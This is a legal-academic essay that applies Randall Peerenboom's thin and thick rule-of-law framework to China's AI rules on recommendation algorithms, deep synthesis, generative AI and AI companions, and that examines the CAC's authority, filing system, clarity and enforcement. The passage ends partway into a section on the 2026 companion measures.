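# Thin and Thick Rule of Law in Analyses of Chinese AI Regulation

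## What thin and thick rule of law mean

The rule of law is the idea that law governs the people who hold power as well as the people they rule. Between March 2022 and August 2023, China brought three sets of AI rules into force: provisions on algorithmic recommendation, provisions on deep synthesis, and interim measures on generative AI. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and it covers deepfakes. The lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is both a state body and an office of the Communist Party. The rules clearly bind companies, but it is less clear whether law also binds the officials who write and enforce them, which is why people ask whether the rules amount to rule of law.

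Much of the answer depends on what "rule of law" means. The legal scholar Randall Peerenboom (2002) classified the term's meanings with China in mind in *Let One Hundred Flowers Bloom, One Hundred Schools Contend*, and developed the scheme at length in a book published the same year, *China's Long March toward Rule of Law*. He wrote two decades before the three AI rules, so anyone who applies his terms to them is extending his framework, not reporting his findings.

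### The thin conception

A thin theory covers the formal features that any legal system needs in order to work as law, whether the country is democratic or not, capitalist or socialist, liberal or theocratic. For Peerenboom the minimum is that law places meaningful restraints on state actors. To this he adds ten elements:

1. Bodies with the authority to make law do so, under procedural rules for lawmaking.
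2. Laws are public and readily accessible.
3. Laws are general: they do not target a particular person, and they treat people in similar situations alike.
4. Laws are relatively clear.
5. Laws generally look forward and do not punish past conduct.
6. Laws are consistent on the whole.
7. Laws are relatively stable.
8. Officials apply laws fairly.
9. Officials enforce laws, so that the gap between the books and practice is narrow.
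10. Laws are reasonably acceptable to most of the people they affect, or at least to the key groups.

Most of Peerenboom's list of ten comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. *The Rule of Law in China* (Wang 2004) lists Fuller's eight principles as generality, promulgation, prospectivity, clarity, consistency, constancy, a ban on demanding the impossible, and congruence between declared rules and what officials do. Peerenboom includes seven of these, gives the ban on impossible demands no entry of its own, and adds authorised lawmaking, fair application and acceptability.

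Peerenboom includes acceptability on the formal list for a practical reason, though it seems out of place there. Forcing people to obey every law takes a lot of resources, and having many valid laws that people ignore undermines the system. He does not mean that the laws must be good. Majorities have supported immoral laws, and many laws, such as the one that sets which side of the road cars drive on, serve no moral purpose.

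The other main debt is to Joseph Raz, a legal positivist, meaning a theorist who holds that what the law is does not depend on its merits. In Wang's summary, Raz's list leans towards institutions: independent and accessible courts, fair hearings, judicial review of legislation and administrative action, and limits on the discretion of crime-fighting agencies. Raz and Fuller disagreed about whether such principles are moral. Fuller called his principles the inner morality of law and held that a system that fails completely on any one of them is not a legal system. Raz compared conformity to the rule of law to sharpness in a knife, which makes it a good knife whatever its user intends.

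A thin account of the rule of law covers more than the wording of statutes. Peerenboom's thin theory also includes purposes (stability, limits on arbitrary government, predictability, fair settlement of disputes, legitimacy) and the institutions and procedures that serve them, such as impartial tribunals, a chance to present evidence, and bodies that implement laws. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that Fuller's eight formal principles need a matching list of procedural ones.

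### Four thick conceptions for China

A thick conception starts from the thin elements and adds a political morality: a type of economy, a form of government and a view of rights. Peerenboom divided Chinese opinion into four such conceptions.

| Type | Economy | Political order | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statist Socialist | Market economy with heavy regulation and more public ownership than elsewhere | Single-party rule; elections only at the lowest level; the Party sets society's moral agenda | Grants from the state; subsistence, stability and collective rights come first |
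| Neo-Authoritarian | Market economy under active state management | Single-party rule; elections absent, local or controlled; somewhat more room for civil society | Interests to weigh against others; order before freedom; limits on criticism of government |
| Communitarian | Market economy with more intervention than liberals accept | Multiparty elections at every level, though perhaps not yet; leaders set the moral agenda | Interests to weigh against others; harmony and stability often outweigh autonomy |
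| Liberal Democratic | Free market with minimal regulation | Multiparty elections at every level; a neutral, limited state | Civil and political rights first, even against the majority's interest |

All four accept a market economy, so the economic column distinguishes them less than the other two columns do. They differ most on speech and thought. Neo-Authoritarians would restrict the right to criticise the government. Statist Socialists would restrict it so broadly that criticism became impossible in practice, and they prefer unity of thought to freedom of thought. The types also differ on how separate law should be from politics. Liberal Democrats want a high degree of separation, with judges who hold office for life. Statist Socialists accept a moderate to low degree. Their courts would decide particular cases without Party approval of the judgment, but the legislature and even Party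 organs could supervise them.

Peerenboom attributed Statist Socialist rule of law to Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and other central leaders. He linked Neo-Authoritarianism with the former Party leader Zhao Ziyang and his think tank, and the Liberal Democratic position with scholars such as Liu Junning and with exiles. No scholar in China had worked out a full Communitarian theory, but he thought this type came closest to what most citizens wanted, because majorities in polls put growth or order ahead of democracy. He added that polls in China should be treated with caution.

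Peerenboom's four types are ideal types, distilled from writings and thousands of conversations, and he warned that no person or group need match one exactly. In *Ideological Conflict and the Rule of Law in Contemporary China*, Seppänen raises a deeper problem with such typologies. He argues that by stressing a few features, scholars have imagined types that no politician or scholar ever found appealing. His example is the "Socialist Legality" that Western jurists constructed during the Cold War as a foil for their own ideal. This criticism is weaker against Peerenboom's Statist Socialist type, which he took largely from a sitting government's statements and practice, than against his Communitarian type, which he called the most hypothetical of the four.

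### Rule by law, and the word *fazhi*

Under rule by law, rulers govern through law but are not meaningfully bound by it. Peerenboom does not count this as rule of law, even in the thin sense. He distinguishes the two by the purpose of law rather than its performance. If law is only a tool of the regime, as in imperial China and under Mao, the system is rule by law. If a system accepts the principle that law binds officials, but many of them escape it, it may be a very bad attempt at rule of law, but it is no longer rule by law. Using law as an instrument does not by itself distinguish the two, since every government does so.

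Other theorists define the thin rule of law differently. Brian Tamanaha, whose ladder of versions Seppänen reproduces, counts rule by law as the thinnest formal version of the rule of law, one rung below formal legality. A writer who follows Tamanaha can therefore describe as "thin" a system whose rulers govern through statutes but are not bound by them. Peerenboom's definition of "thin" excludes such a system, so readers of work on China need to know which definition an author is using.

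The Chinese terms 法治 (rule of law) and 法制 (legal system) are easy to confuse because both are romanized as *fazhi*. Albert Chen, in *Toward a Legal Enlightenment*, records that 法治 appeared in a few official documents in the early years of the People's Republic, and that officials rejected the concept as "bourgeois" during and after the Anti-Rightist Movement of 1957. It returned in 1996, when Jiang Zemin adopted the slogan *yifa zhiguo* (ruling the country in accordance with law), together with the aim of a socialist rule of law state. A 1999 amendment added both to the constitution.

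The pinyin *yifa zhiguo* also stands for two different phrases. The official one, 依法治国, means ruling in accordance with law. The other, 以法治国, which scholars used in the late 1970s, means something closer to using law to rule. Seppänen notes that even the official phrase has come to suggest a thinner and more instrumental idea than *fazhi* (法治). Some Chinese writers insisted on the difference. Dong Yuyu, whom Peerenboom cites, held that *yifa zhiguo* falls short of *fazhi* even if it includes the supremacy of law, because *fazhi* also requires peace, order, freedom and justice. Readers of an English translation of a Party document therefore can't tell much from the words "rule of law" about which idea is meant.

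### How the layers fit together

Peerenboom pictures the relation between thin and thick rule of law as concentric circles. The thin elements form the smallest circle. A thick conception surrounds them, a wider social and political philosophy surrounds that, and the outermost circle is a general view of the world, which might include metaphysics and religion.

If every thick version contains the thin one, then a system that fails the thin test fails every thick test too, including the Statist Socialist test. A government therefore cannot excuse secret rules or officials unbound by law by saying it follows a socialist rule of law rather than a liberal one. No public state law set out the Party's part in appointing judges or the role of the Political-Legal Committees, the Party bodies that pass policy to the courts and sometimes help decide difficult cases. Peerenboom wrote that even a Statist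 Socialist rule of law would require the law to spell out these roles. He also held that any supporter of rule of law, whatever their politics, would question how the government suppressed dissidents, since it often denied them rights under its own Criminal Procedure Law, such as an open trial and contact with a lawyer.

A system that passes the thin test could belong to any of the four types or to a mixture of them. But no real legal system is only thin, since each one operates in a particular political, economic and cultural setting. That setting affects even the thin elements, so the thin test narrows political disagreement without removing it. Socialists and liberals, for example, can agree that only an authorised body may make law but disagree about whether voters must elect its members.

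Both American and Chinese law have a thick layer, though the content differs, and the thin test applies to both countries. It is therefore a mistake to sum up the framework as "China is thin, the West is thick". *Randall Peerenboom, China's Long March Toward the? Rule of Law* (Choukroune 2003), a critical review of Peerenboom's book, comes close to this misreading when it presents the thin rule of law as a concept with "Chinese characteristics". In Peerenboom's framework, the Chinese characteristics belong to the thick layer, and the thin layer is what China would share with all other countries.

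### The case for thin theories, and the objections

Raz gave the basic argument for a thin conception. If the rule of law means the rule of good law, then explaining it requires a complete social philosophy, and the term has no useful function of its own. He accepted that a legal system built on racial segregation and religious persecution could in principle satisfy the rule of law better than the Western democracies do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* describes this separation of the rule of law from democracy, human rights and social justice as controversial among philosophers.

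Peerenboom sees the appeal of a thin standard as mainly practical. People with opposed politics can use it as a shared benchmark, and a Chinese official is more likely to take seriously a complaint that a regulation is secret or self-contradictory than a complaint that China is not a liberal democracy. Even the term "rule of law" can cause difficulty. When the United States and China agreed on a legal reform project at their 1997 summit, the Chinese side rejected that name and preferred "legal cooperation". Some Chinese scholars also favoured the thin version for a domestic reason. They thought China had long valued just results in particular cases over regular procedure, which left officials with wide discretion, and that an emphasis on rules would correct this.

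Chinese critics objected that an authoritarian government could use a thin rule of law to strengthen itself while passing illiberal laws, such as broad state secrets laws or a requirement that every social group register with the authorities. Peerenboom largely concedes this. He replies that democracies also pass illiberal laws, and that American political activists regularly lost free speech cases well into the twentieth century under a legal system that many would still call rule of law. He also admits that a fair trial under a repressive law may seem a hollow victory to the person who goes to prison.

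Some critics go further and say that if the thin rule of law is compatible with Nazi Germany, it is not worth having. Peerenboom gives four replies. First, historians and lawyers dispute whether Nazi Germany met even the thin standard. Second, a regime that commits genocide deserves a more direct condemnation than the charge that it violates the rule of law. Third, modern states have international human rights obligations, which a government that takes law seriously must honour. Fourth, requiring laws to be just would reopen the dispute that the thin theory was meant to avoid, since liberals, socialists and Confucians disagree about what justice is. The third reply is the weakest because it brings some moral content back in through treaties, and Peerenboom himself says that the content of those rights is open to considerable debate.

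The most damaging objection concerns the word "meaningful", which leaves unclear how much restraint on officials is enough. Peerenboom explores the problem using a simpler element, consistency. He asks whether a system would be disqualified if 20, 40 or 80 per cent of its local regulations conflicted with national law, and whether it would matter if the figure were falling. He finds no non-arbitrary place to draw the line. As an alternative, he considers a sliding scale, on which any system with a credible commitment to the principle that law binds the state counts as rule of law, and observers then grade how well it does. Japan and Germany might score nine out of ten, and China two. But "rule of law" is a term of praise, and few people would apply it to a system that scored two. He ends by treating the standard as a rough tool for comparing systems and tracking reform.

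That is a reasonable use for it, but it leaves the vagueness in the one requirement that separates rule of law from rule by law. Peerenboom's evidence shows how hard it is to judge whether a system meets that requirement. Plaintiffs in China prevailed in about 40 per cent of suits against government agencies in the mid-1990s, counting cases they withdrew because the agency backed down, compared with 12 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in Japan and Taiwan. He points out that the high figure might mean that courts restrained officials, or that officials broke the law more often. Chinese courts convicted 15,670 people of economic crimes in 1998, of whom three were officials of ministerial rank. He also allows that a system might meet the thin standard in commercial law and fail it in political cases, as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore arguably did at times.

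Choukroune rejects dividing the rule of law into thin and thick versions, which she thinks taints its meaning. She argues that the rule of law is inseparable from democracy, that it exists to limit state power and protect the person, and that it includes the separation of powers and judicial independence. She cites the Copenhagen Declaration of 1990, which calls democracy integral to the rule of law, and the preamble to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which names the two as twin principles. These texts show what the governments that adopted them were committed to, but not that one cannot exist without the other. Peerenboom offered Hong Kong, five years after its return to China, as an example of a place with rule of law but without full democracy. Her other criticism is harder to answer. She asks, in effect, why Peerenboom works so hard to prove that rule of law can survive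 under an authoritarian party if he wanted a merely formal definition. He grants that single-party rule poses a real difficulty, because voters in a democracy can remove a government, whereas a single ruling party must give up some of its power voluntarily or lose it by force.

Writing a year after Choukroune, Wang defends the thin version as the right goal for China at that stage. First, he argues, no legal system can exist without Fuller's principles. Second, China's rulers would resist democracy but had less reason to resist building legal institutions. Third, even a thin rule of law constrains arbitrary power and lets people plan their lives. Fourth, a reader who rejects Fuller's moral claims should still prefer building legal institutions to not building them, provided there are signs that this serves good ends. Wang also addresses the standard objection to Fuller, made by the philosopher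 H. L. A. Hart, that poisoning has principles of efficient practice too, yet nobody calls them a morality. He answers that rules against secret or retroactive laws are also ideals of fairness, whereas the poisoner's rules conflict with morality.

Wang's claim about the rulers' resistance is doubtful. Leaders may well welcome courts and statutes that discipline local officials, but a thin rule of law in the full sense would also restrain the leaders themselves, and they have as much reason to resist that as they do elections. Wang adds judicial independence to Fuller's list and regards the result as only a first stage toward a version that protects individual rights.

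### Where Peerenboom thought China was going

In 2002 Peerenboom argued that China was moving from rule by law towards a system that would meet the thin requirements, though probably not towards the Liberal Democratic version. He judged that China still fell short of the thin minimum, and that its treatment of dissidents was only part of the reason. Everyday defects unrelated to politics were at least as troubling: inconsistent regulations, weak checks on administrative discretion, and a wide gap between law and practice.

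The evidence for movement toward rule of law included the 1982 constitution, which placed the Party and its members under the law; administrative statutes that gave citizens grounds to challenge officials; and the 1999 constitutional amendment. Sceptics replied that a regime seeking more efficient rule by law would have made much the same reforms. Peerenboom agreed that many of the reforms fitted both accounts, but asked why the burden of proof should fall on him alone. He thought some reforms, such as permitting private law firms, went beyond what efficient control required. In Peerenboom (2003), *The X-Files*, he complained that foreign scholars unduly dismissed such signs. The same article also includes an anecdote that supports the sceptics, in which several professors at a Party school in Wuhan responded to his talk by openly questioning whether rule of law was possible in China without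 further political reform.

He based his forecast on pressures outside the leadership's control: the needs of a market economy, foreign investors, membership of the World Trade Organization, citizens' demand for justice, and the regime's wish for legitimacy. He expected these together to outweigh senior leaders' reluctance, although the Party's needs would prevail for some time on issues that threatened its survival. Specialists have since disputed the forecast, and Albert Chen, in *“China’s Long March Toward Rule of Law” or “China’s Turn Against Law”?*, contrasts it with Carl Minzner's opposite diagnosis, published in 2011.

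## Do China's AI rules meet the thin requirements?

The scholars who study China's AI rules mostly do not use Peerenboom's vocabulary, and none of those cited below test the rules against his ten elements. This section applies his list to evidence they gathered for other purposes, so its conclusions are inferences from their work rather than their findings. Because the same facts often bear on several elements, the section discusses the elements in four groups: authority, publicity and acceptability, clarity, and enforcement.

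### The rules and their successors

The CAC led the work on all three AI rules, and other central bodies co-signed each of them.

| Rule | Issuers | First draft | In force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator | August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend, rank, search or filter content, or schedule work |
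| Deep synthesis | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry | January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes |
| Generative AI | CAC and six other bodies | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in China |

All three are departmental rules, meaning binding legislation from a ministry-level body. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the recommendation provisions as departmental rules. Such rules rank below statutes and the State Council's administrative regulations.

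The main tool is algorithm filing. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how it trained and deployed its algorithm, and must assess the algorithm's security. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) shows that the recommendation provisions created the registry and that regulators then reused it for deep synthesis and generative AI.

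Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a law-firm guide from 2026, lists the rules that have followed. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. Trial measures on ethics review took effect in March 2026, and interim measures on AI companions in July. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance and supervision, but it sets out no detailed duties. China still had no general AI law in mid-2026. The State Council promised in its May 2026 plan to speed up work on one, but the government had not published a draft.

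### Authority

On paper, China's Legislation Law restrains officials in the way a thin rule of law needs, by limiting what a departmental rule may do. Under Article 91, in the translation published as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule must implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that basis, it may not reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or enlarge the issuing body's own powers. Article 104 bars retroactive rules unless they better protect rights, and the State Council may annul a rule that exceeds these limits.

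It is uncertain whether the AI rules stay within the authority that statutes give them. The generative AI measures cite statutes on data, personal information and scientific progress as their basis. But Angela Zhang points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 draft article, that the filing duty began in a departmental rule. It is debatable whether the broad supervisory clauses in the statutes are enough to support that duty. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law gives later AI rules a firmer legal basis, but it was added years after the filing duty began.

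The larger doubt is about the CAC's legal authority to make rules. In DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the legal scholar Jamie Horsley concluded that the CAC did not appear to be an administrative agency in the formal sense, even when it carried out state functions. Its predecessor began in 2011 as an office in the Party's propaganda system. In 2018 the State Council described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Its power to make rules was fairly clear for online content and cross-border data, but not for other subjects.

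The co-signatures help here, because the industry ministry and the market regulator are ordinary state bodies with their own rulemaking powers. But the co-signatures do not cover everything. For example, the labour ministry did not sign the recommendation provisions, although they protect delivery workers from harsh algorithmic scheduling.

The legislature has since narrowed the gap. Until March 2023, the Legislation Law let only State Council agencies issue departmental rules. An amendment then extended this power to bodies "prescribed by law". NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the amendment, gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. It argues that the change also brings such bodies under the Legislation Law's limits. The commentary does not discuss the CAC, which would still need a statute granting it that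 power. Of the three AI rules, only the generative AI measures came after the amendment.

Horsley also found that the CAC did not publish much of what ordinary agencies publish: its internal structure, a formal statement of its duties, a yearly rulemaking agenda, its budget, or annual reports on open government. Outside review of its rules is also limited. Article 110 allows citizens and companies to ask the national legislature to review administrative and local regulations, but not departmental rules such as the CAC's. The State Council holds the power to annul those rules. In 2018 Xi Jinping chaired the Party commission above the CAC, and the premier, who heads the State Council, was one of his deputies on it. The State Council therefore seems very unlikely to annul a rule that the commission wanted.

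### Publicity and acceptability

The CAC published a draft of each of the three rules before the final text. It opened the generative AI draft for comment from 11 April to 10 May 2023 (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*) and published the final version on 13 July. The usual comment period is thirty days, though Horsley found that the CAC sometimes allowed less.

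The text changed a good deal in those three months.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CAC alone | CAC and six other bodies |
| Scope | Not limited to public-facing services | Only services offered to the public |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before offering a service to the public | Only services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that content and training data are accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
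| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain, with no deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end the service | Warnings or limits on functions also allowed |

The Library of Congress (2023) recorded the change to the security assessment, and Angela Zhang traced most of the other changes. The accuracy clause matters most for the thin test. Sheehan thought a chatbot might be unable to satisfy the draft version. If so, the clause would have violated Fuller's rule against demanding the impossible. A law that nobody can obey will also fail Peerenboom's tests of enforcement and acceptability.

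Zou and Zhang attribute the CAC's concessions to feedback from companies, academics and others during the consultation. Angela Zhang attributes them to bargaining within the government, in which ministries that wanted growth prevailed over those that wanted control. Both may be true. Peerenboom's tenth element concerns whether the key groups can accept a law, not whether they helped write it, so the choice between these explanations hardly matters for his purposes. Ordinary users gained less than industry. They can complain to the authorities about a provider, but Zou and Zhang note that the measures give them no way to appeal when a provider cuts off their account.

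### Clarity: a chatbot from filing to launch

The duty to file applies to generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization", according to the English text on the legal database CYRILLA. The three AI rules do not explicitly define either phrase. A company whose chatbot suggests recipes could reasonably conclude from this wording that it need not file.

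The final text narrowed the duty to services able to sway public opinion. However, Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, report that in practice the duty reaches every public-facing AI service, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users. Angela Zhang considered the narrower scope a significant relief for small firms, but it gives them little relief if regulators treat every public chatbot as able to sway opinion.

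The recipe company files through an online portal. It submits its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a security self-assessment on a template for generative AI. It also describes the product, including the number of monthly users and the protections for minors. The process used to be less demanding. In 2022 a commentary from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cited a review of the portal which found that many answers were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters.

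If the company offers its own large model, it also files separately with the local CAC office. It hands over its data-labelling rules, blocked keyword lists and test questions, then goes through repeated consultation and testing. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. A 2025 national standard is in effect the pass mark. An approved service receives a filing number, which some app stores now require before they list a new app. After that, the company has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed.

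Pi and colleagues call the filing process pre-market approval, and Angela Zhang calls it a licensing requirement, although "filing" suggests that the company merely informs the regulator. Horsley explains that applicants for an administrative licence in China have statutory rights to give their views, to appeal and to sue. A regulator that calls its approval process "filing" could avoid the duties that come with those rights. According to Zou and Zhang, it is also unclear how filing affects a company's later liability.

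However, by November 2025 the registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, three-quarters of which had registered only one. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch of its best-known model. Thousands of mostly small companies have evidently learned what the CAC wants, so the system is more predictable than the wording of its rules suggests. But the CAC publishes only approved filings, so outsiders cannot work out how many applications fail or why. It releases these filings in batches of Word documents that give little beyond the algorithm's name, type, owner and purpose.

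The rules have also fallen short on stability and consistency. The CAC finalised the deep synthesis provisions five days before the release of ChatGPT. Less than five months later, it issued draft rules on generative AI that, in Sheehan's view, covered almost the same subject matter. Zou and Zhang write that officials have never explained how the two sets of rules relate to each other.

### Enforcement and fair application

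Angela Zhang argues that the generative AI measures do more to send a message than to protect the public. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that law changes behaviour partly by conveying information and helping people coordinate, apart from any threat of punishment. Chinese agencies and courts answer to the leadership above them, so they watch for signs of what it wants. A rule that seven bodies have agreed on is a more credible sign than a speech. The final measures dropped the draft's harshest clauses, which showed investors and regulators that the leadership favoured growth. She therefore expected strict control of content and lenient enforcement of nearly everything else. She added that interim measures are a weak commitment because the government can easily replace them.

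In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) read the same measures the opposite way. They think regulators knew that the rules would slow generative AI and may well have intended this, because the leadership feared the political risks. Later evidence fits Zhang's reading better. Generative AI accounts for nearly 88 per cent of registrations, and Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm, which would be odd if national policy were to hold the industry back.

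If Zhang is right, the rules do poorly on Peerenboom's ninth element, which requires a narrow gap between the law as written and the law in practice. Lenience can also end suddenly. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against companies that had failed to file, used poor security reviews, mishandled training data or left AI content unlabelled, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints. The campaign went well beyond content control, so it counts somewhat against Zhang's forecast. It may have narrowed the gap between text and practice, but under enforcement by campaign, a company can be left alone for two years and then punished for something its competitors are still doing. Legal 500 describes the campaign but gives no count of penalties, so its scale and fairness are unknown.

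Officials have sometimes acted before there was a rule to enforce. Angela Zhang reports that by February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, two months before the CAC published its draft generative AI measures. Around the start of August, two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. The deep synthesis provisions were already in force, however, and might have provided a legal basis.

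The fullest example of the CAC's conduct comes from data security rather than AI. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, raised 4.4 billion dollars on the New York stock market at the end of June 2021. Two days later, on 2 July, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. It soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. The rules then provided for a review when a company bought or installed products or services that might endanger cybersecurity. Horsley could not see how a share sale met that standard, and no Chinese law required DiDi to get approval for one. On 10 July the CAC proposed new rules that would require certain companies with data on more than a million people to undergo a review before listing abroad.

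The review of DiDi took more than a year, although it was supposed to take 45 days, or up to three and a half months in a contested case. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 1.2 billion dollars under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. It listed many violations in a published interview with an unnamed official, but did not explain what had prompted the review, and it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Two of the three laws took effect in September and November 2021, after the review had begun. Without the full decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC punished DiDi for conduct that predated those two laws.

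DiDi was an exceptional case, and Horsley accepts that the CAC generally behaves like a normal regulator when it makes rules. It would be unfair to assume the CAC treats every chatbot company this way. But the case shows that the limits on the CAC's jurisdiction and timetable did not constrain it when the stakes were high.

It is also unclear whether a company could have taken the CAC to court. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC. In 2019 a court ruled that the Harbin branch could not be sued because it was not an administrative organ, but in a 2020 case the Shanghai branch was a defendant and seems not to have objected. Legal 500's survey of AI litigation up to 2026 covers copyright, personality rights, defamation, competition and employment, and includes no challenge to the CAC.

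### Is European law any clearer?

Regulators outside China also write vague rules, as CSET's commentary argued in 2022 against writers who saw the recommendation provisions as a power grab. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is so broad that full compliance is arguably impossible, and regulators fine far fewer companies than presumably break it. The draft EU AI Act then under discussion required the training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which nobody can guarantee for a very large dataset. The commentary argues that regulators everywhere write loose rules for fast-changing technology and then pursue the clearest abuses.

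This describes the texts fairly but is a weaker defence of the filing trigger, because the CAC can write precise rules. The 2026 measures on AI companions require a new safety assessment when, for example, a service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, thresholds that a company can check for itself.

The two systems also differ in how vague terms develop after they become law. A company fined under the GDPR can challenge the fine in court, and such cases have narrowed the law's terms. In the *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. The AI Act is too new to have a comparable record.

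Chinese courts clarify some loosely worded duties in disputes between private parties. In the country's first case about an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a provider is liable only if it is at fault, and that it should take reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy. That ruling gives companies a usable standard, even though, as Angela Zhang stresses, judges work under close Party oversight. No court appears to have done the same for the filing trigger. The CAC wrote it with its co-signers and determines what it means through its own practice.

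### A verdict on each group

The three AI rules meet the authority requirement as written, though there is some doubt about the CAC's power to issue them. The offline testing of large models does not meet it unless the CAC can point to a legal basis for the testing.

The rules do best on publicity and acceptability. The CAC published them, took comments and removed the demands that companies could not meet. However, it tells the public very little about how it decides individual filings.

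China's AI rules fail on clarity at the most important point, because a company cannot tell from the wording of the filing requirement whether it has to file. Established practice partly makes up for this, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could change that practice without changing the rule.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that China's AI rules meet the thin requirements of enforcement and fair application. There are no published penalty counts or refusal rates to show whether the CAC treats similar companies alike, and no court is known to have held the central CAC to its own rules.

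## Which values the rules carry, compared with European and American law

A rule that met every thin requirement could still serve very different politics. The drafters of China's AI rules stated their politics in clauses that name the values companies must promote and the interests they must protect. The rules contain nothing on elections and little on ownership, so most of the evidence about which of Peerenboom's four thick conceptions they express comes from the clauses on speech, morality and users' rights. None of the scholars discussed below sorted those clauses by Peerenboom's types, so any match is an inference.

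### Official values and user protections

The article numbers in this table follow DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The last column covers the 2026 measures on human-like AI companions and is based on City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

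| Subject | Recommendation | Deep synthesis | Generative AI | Companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official values | Arts. 1, 6, 11 | Arts. 1, 4 | Art. 4(1) | Arts. 8(1), 11(1) |
| National security and public order | Arts. 1, 6 | Arts. 1, 6 | Arts. 1, 4(1) | Arts. 1, 8(1) |
| Leaving or switching off | Art. 17 | – | – | Art. 19 |
| Prices and scheduled workers | Arts. 20, 21 | – | – | – |
| Likeness and personal data | Art. 29 (officials' duty of secrecy) | Art. 14 | Arts. 4(4), 7(3), 11 | Arts. 16, 17 |
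| Minors and older people | Arts. 18, 19 | – | Art. 10 (minors) | Arts. 14, 15 |
| Complaints | Arts. 22, 30 | Art. 12 | Arts. 15, 18 | Art. 21 |

The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, which includes patriotism and harmony as well as democracy, freedom and the rule of law. The Party decides what each value means, so readers can infer little about politics from the words alone.

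The recommendation provisions are the most specific. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 lists the places where approved content must appear, including front pages, hot search terms and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids the same companies to control hot search lists or use algorithms to influence public opinion. Companies must therefore steer attention toward approved content but may not steer it for their own purposes. Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions also requires companies to keep to the "correct political direction".

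Core socialist values appear in the purpose clauses of the first two rules, but only among the duties in the generative AI and companion measures. Leaving them out of the purpose clauses hardly weakens them, because those clauses impose no obligations on companies. Article 4(1) of the generative AI measures, which contains one of the duties, binds everyone who provides or uses a service.

The rules give users substantial protections. Article 17 of the recommendation provisions lets people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a company has attached to them. It also obliges the company to explain an algorithm that greatly affects their interests. CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary on Article 17, welcomed the off switch as a world first but expected difficulties in putting it into practice. Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's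 habits. Article 20 requires platforms that schedule workers by algorithm to protect their pay and rest, though it sets no minimum for either.

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The recommendation provisions set their own fine, up to 100,000 yuan, for breaches of the rules on the off switch and the complaint channel. For breaches of the rules on prices and workers, and of the value clauses in Articles 6 and 11, they refer regulators to other laws. The consent rule for synthesised faces and voices requires the provider to prompt its user to notify the person depicted and obtain that person's consent, so it relies on the user's honesty. The CAC and its co-signers also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final recommendation provisions, as DigiChina notes, although the generative AI measures later required providers to prevent discrimination.

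All four rules require companies to handle complaints, and some also let users complain to regulators. None creates a right to sue, so users have to sue under other laws, such as the Civil Code. In 2024, a voice actor won a case under the Code in the Beijing Internet Court against companies that had used an AI copy of her voice.

### The 2026 measures on AI companions

China's measures on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or teaching tools. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI.

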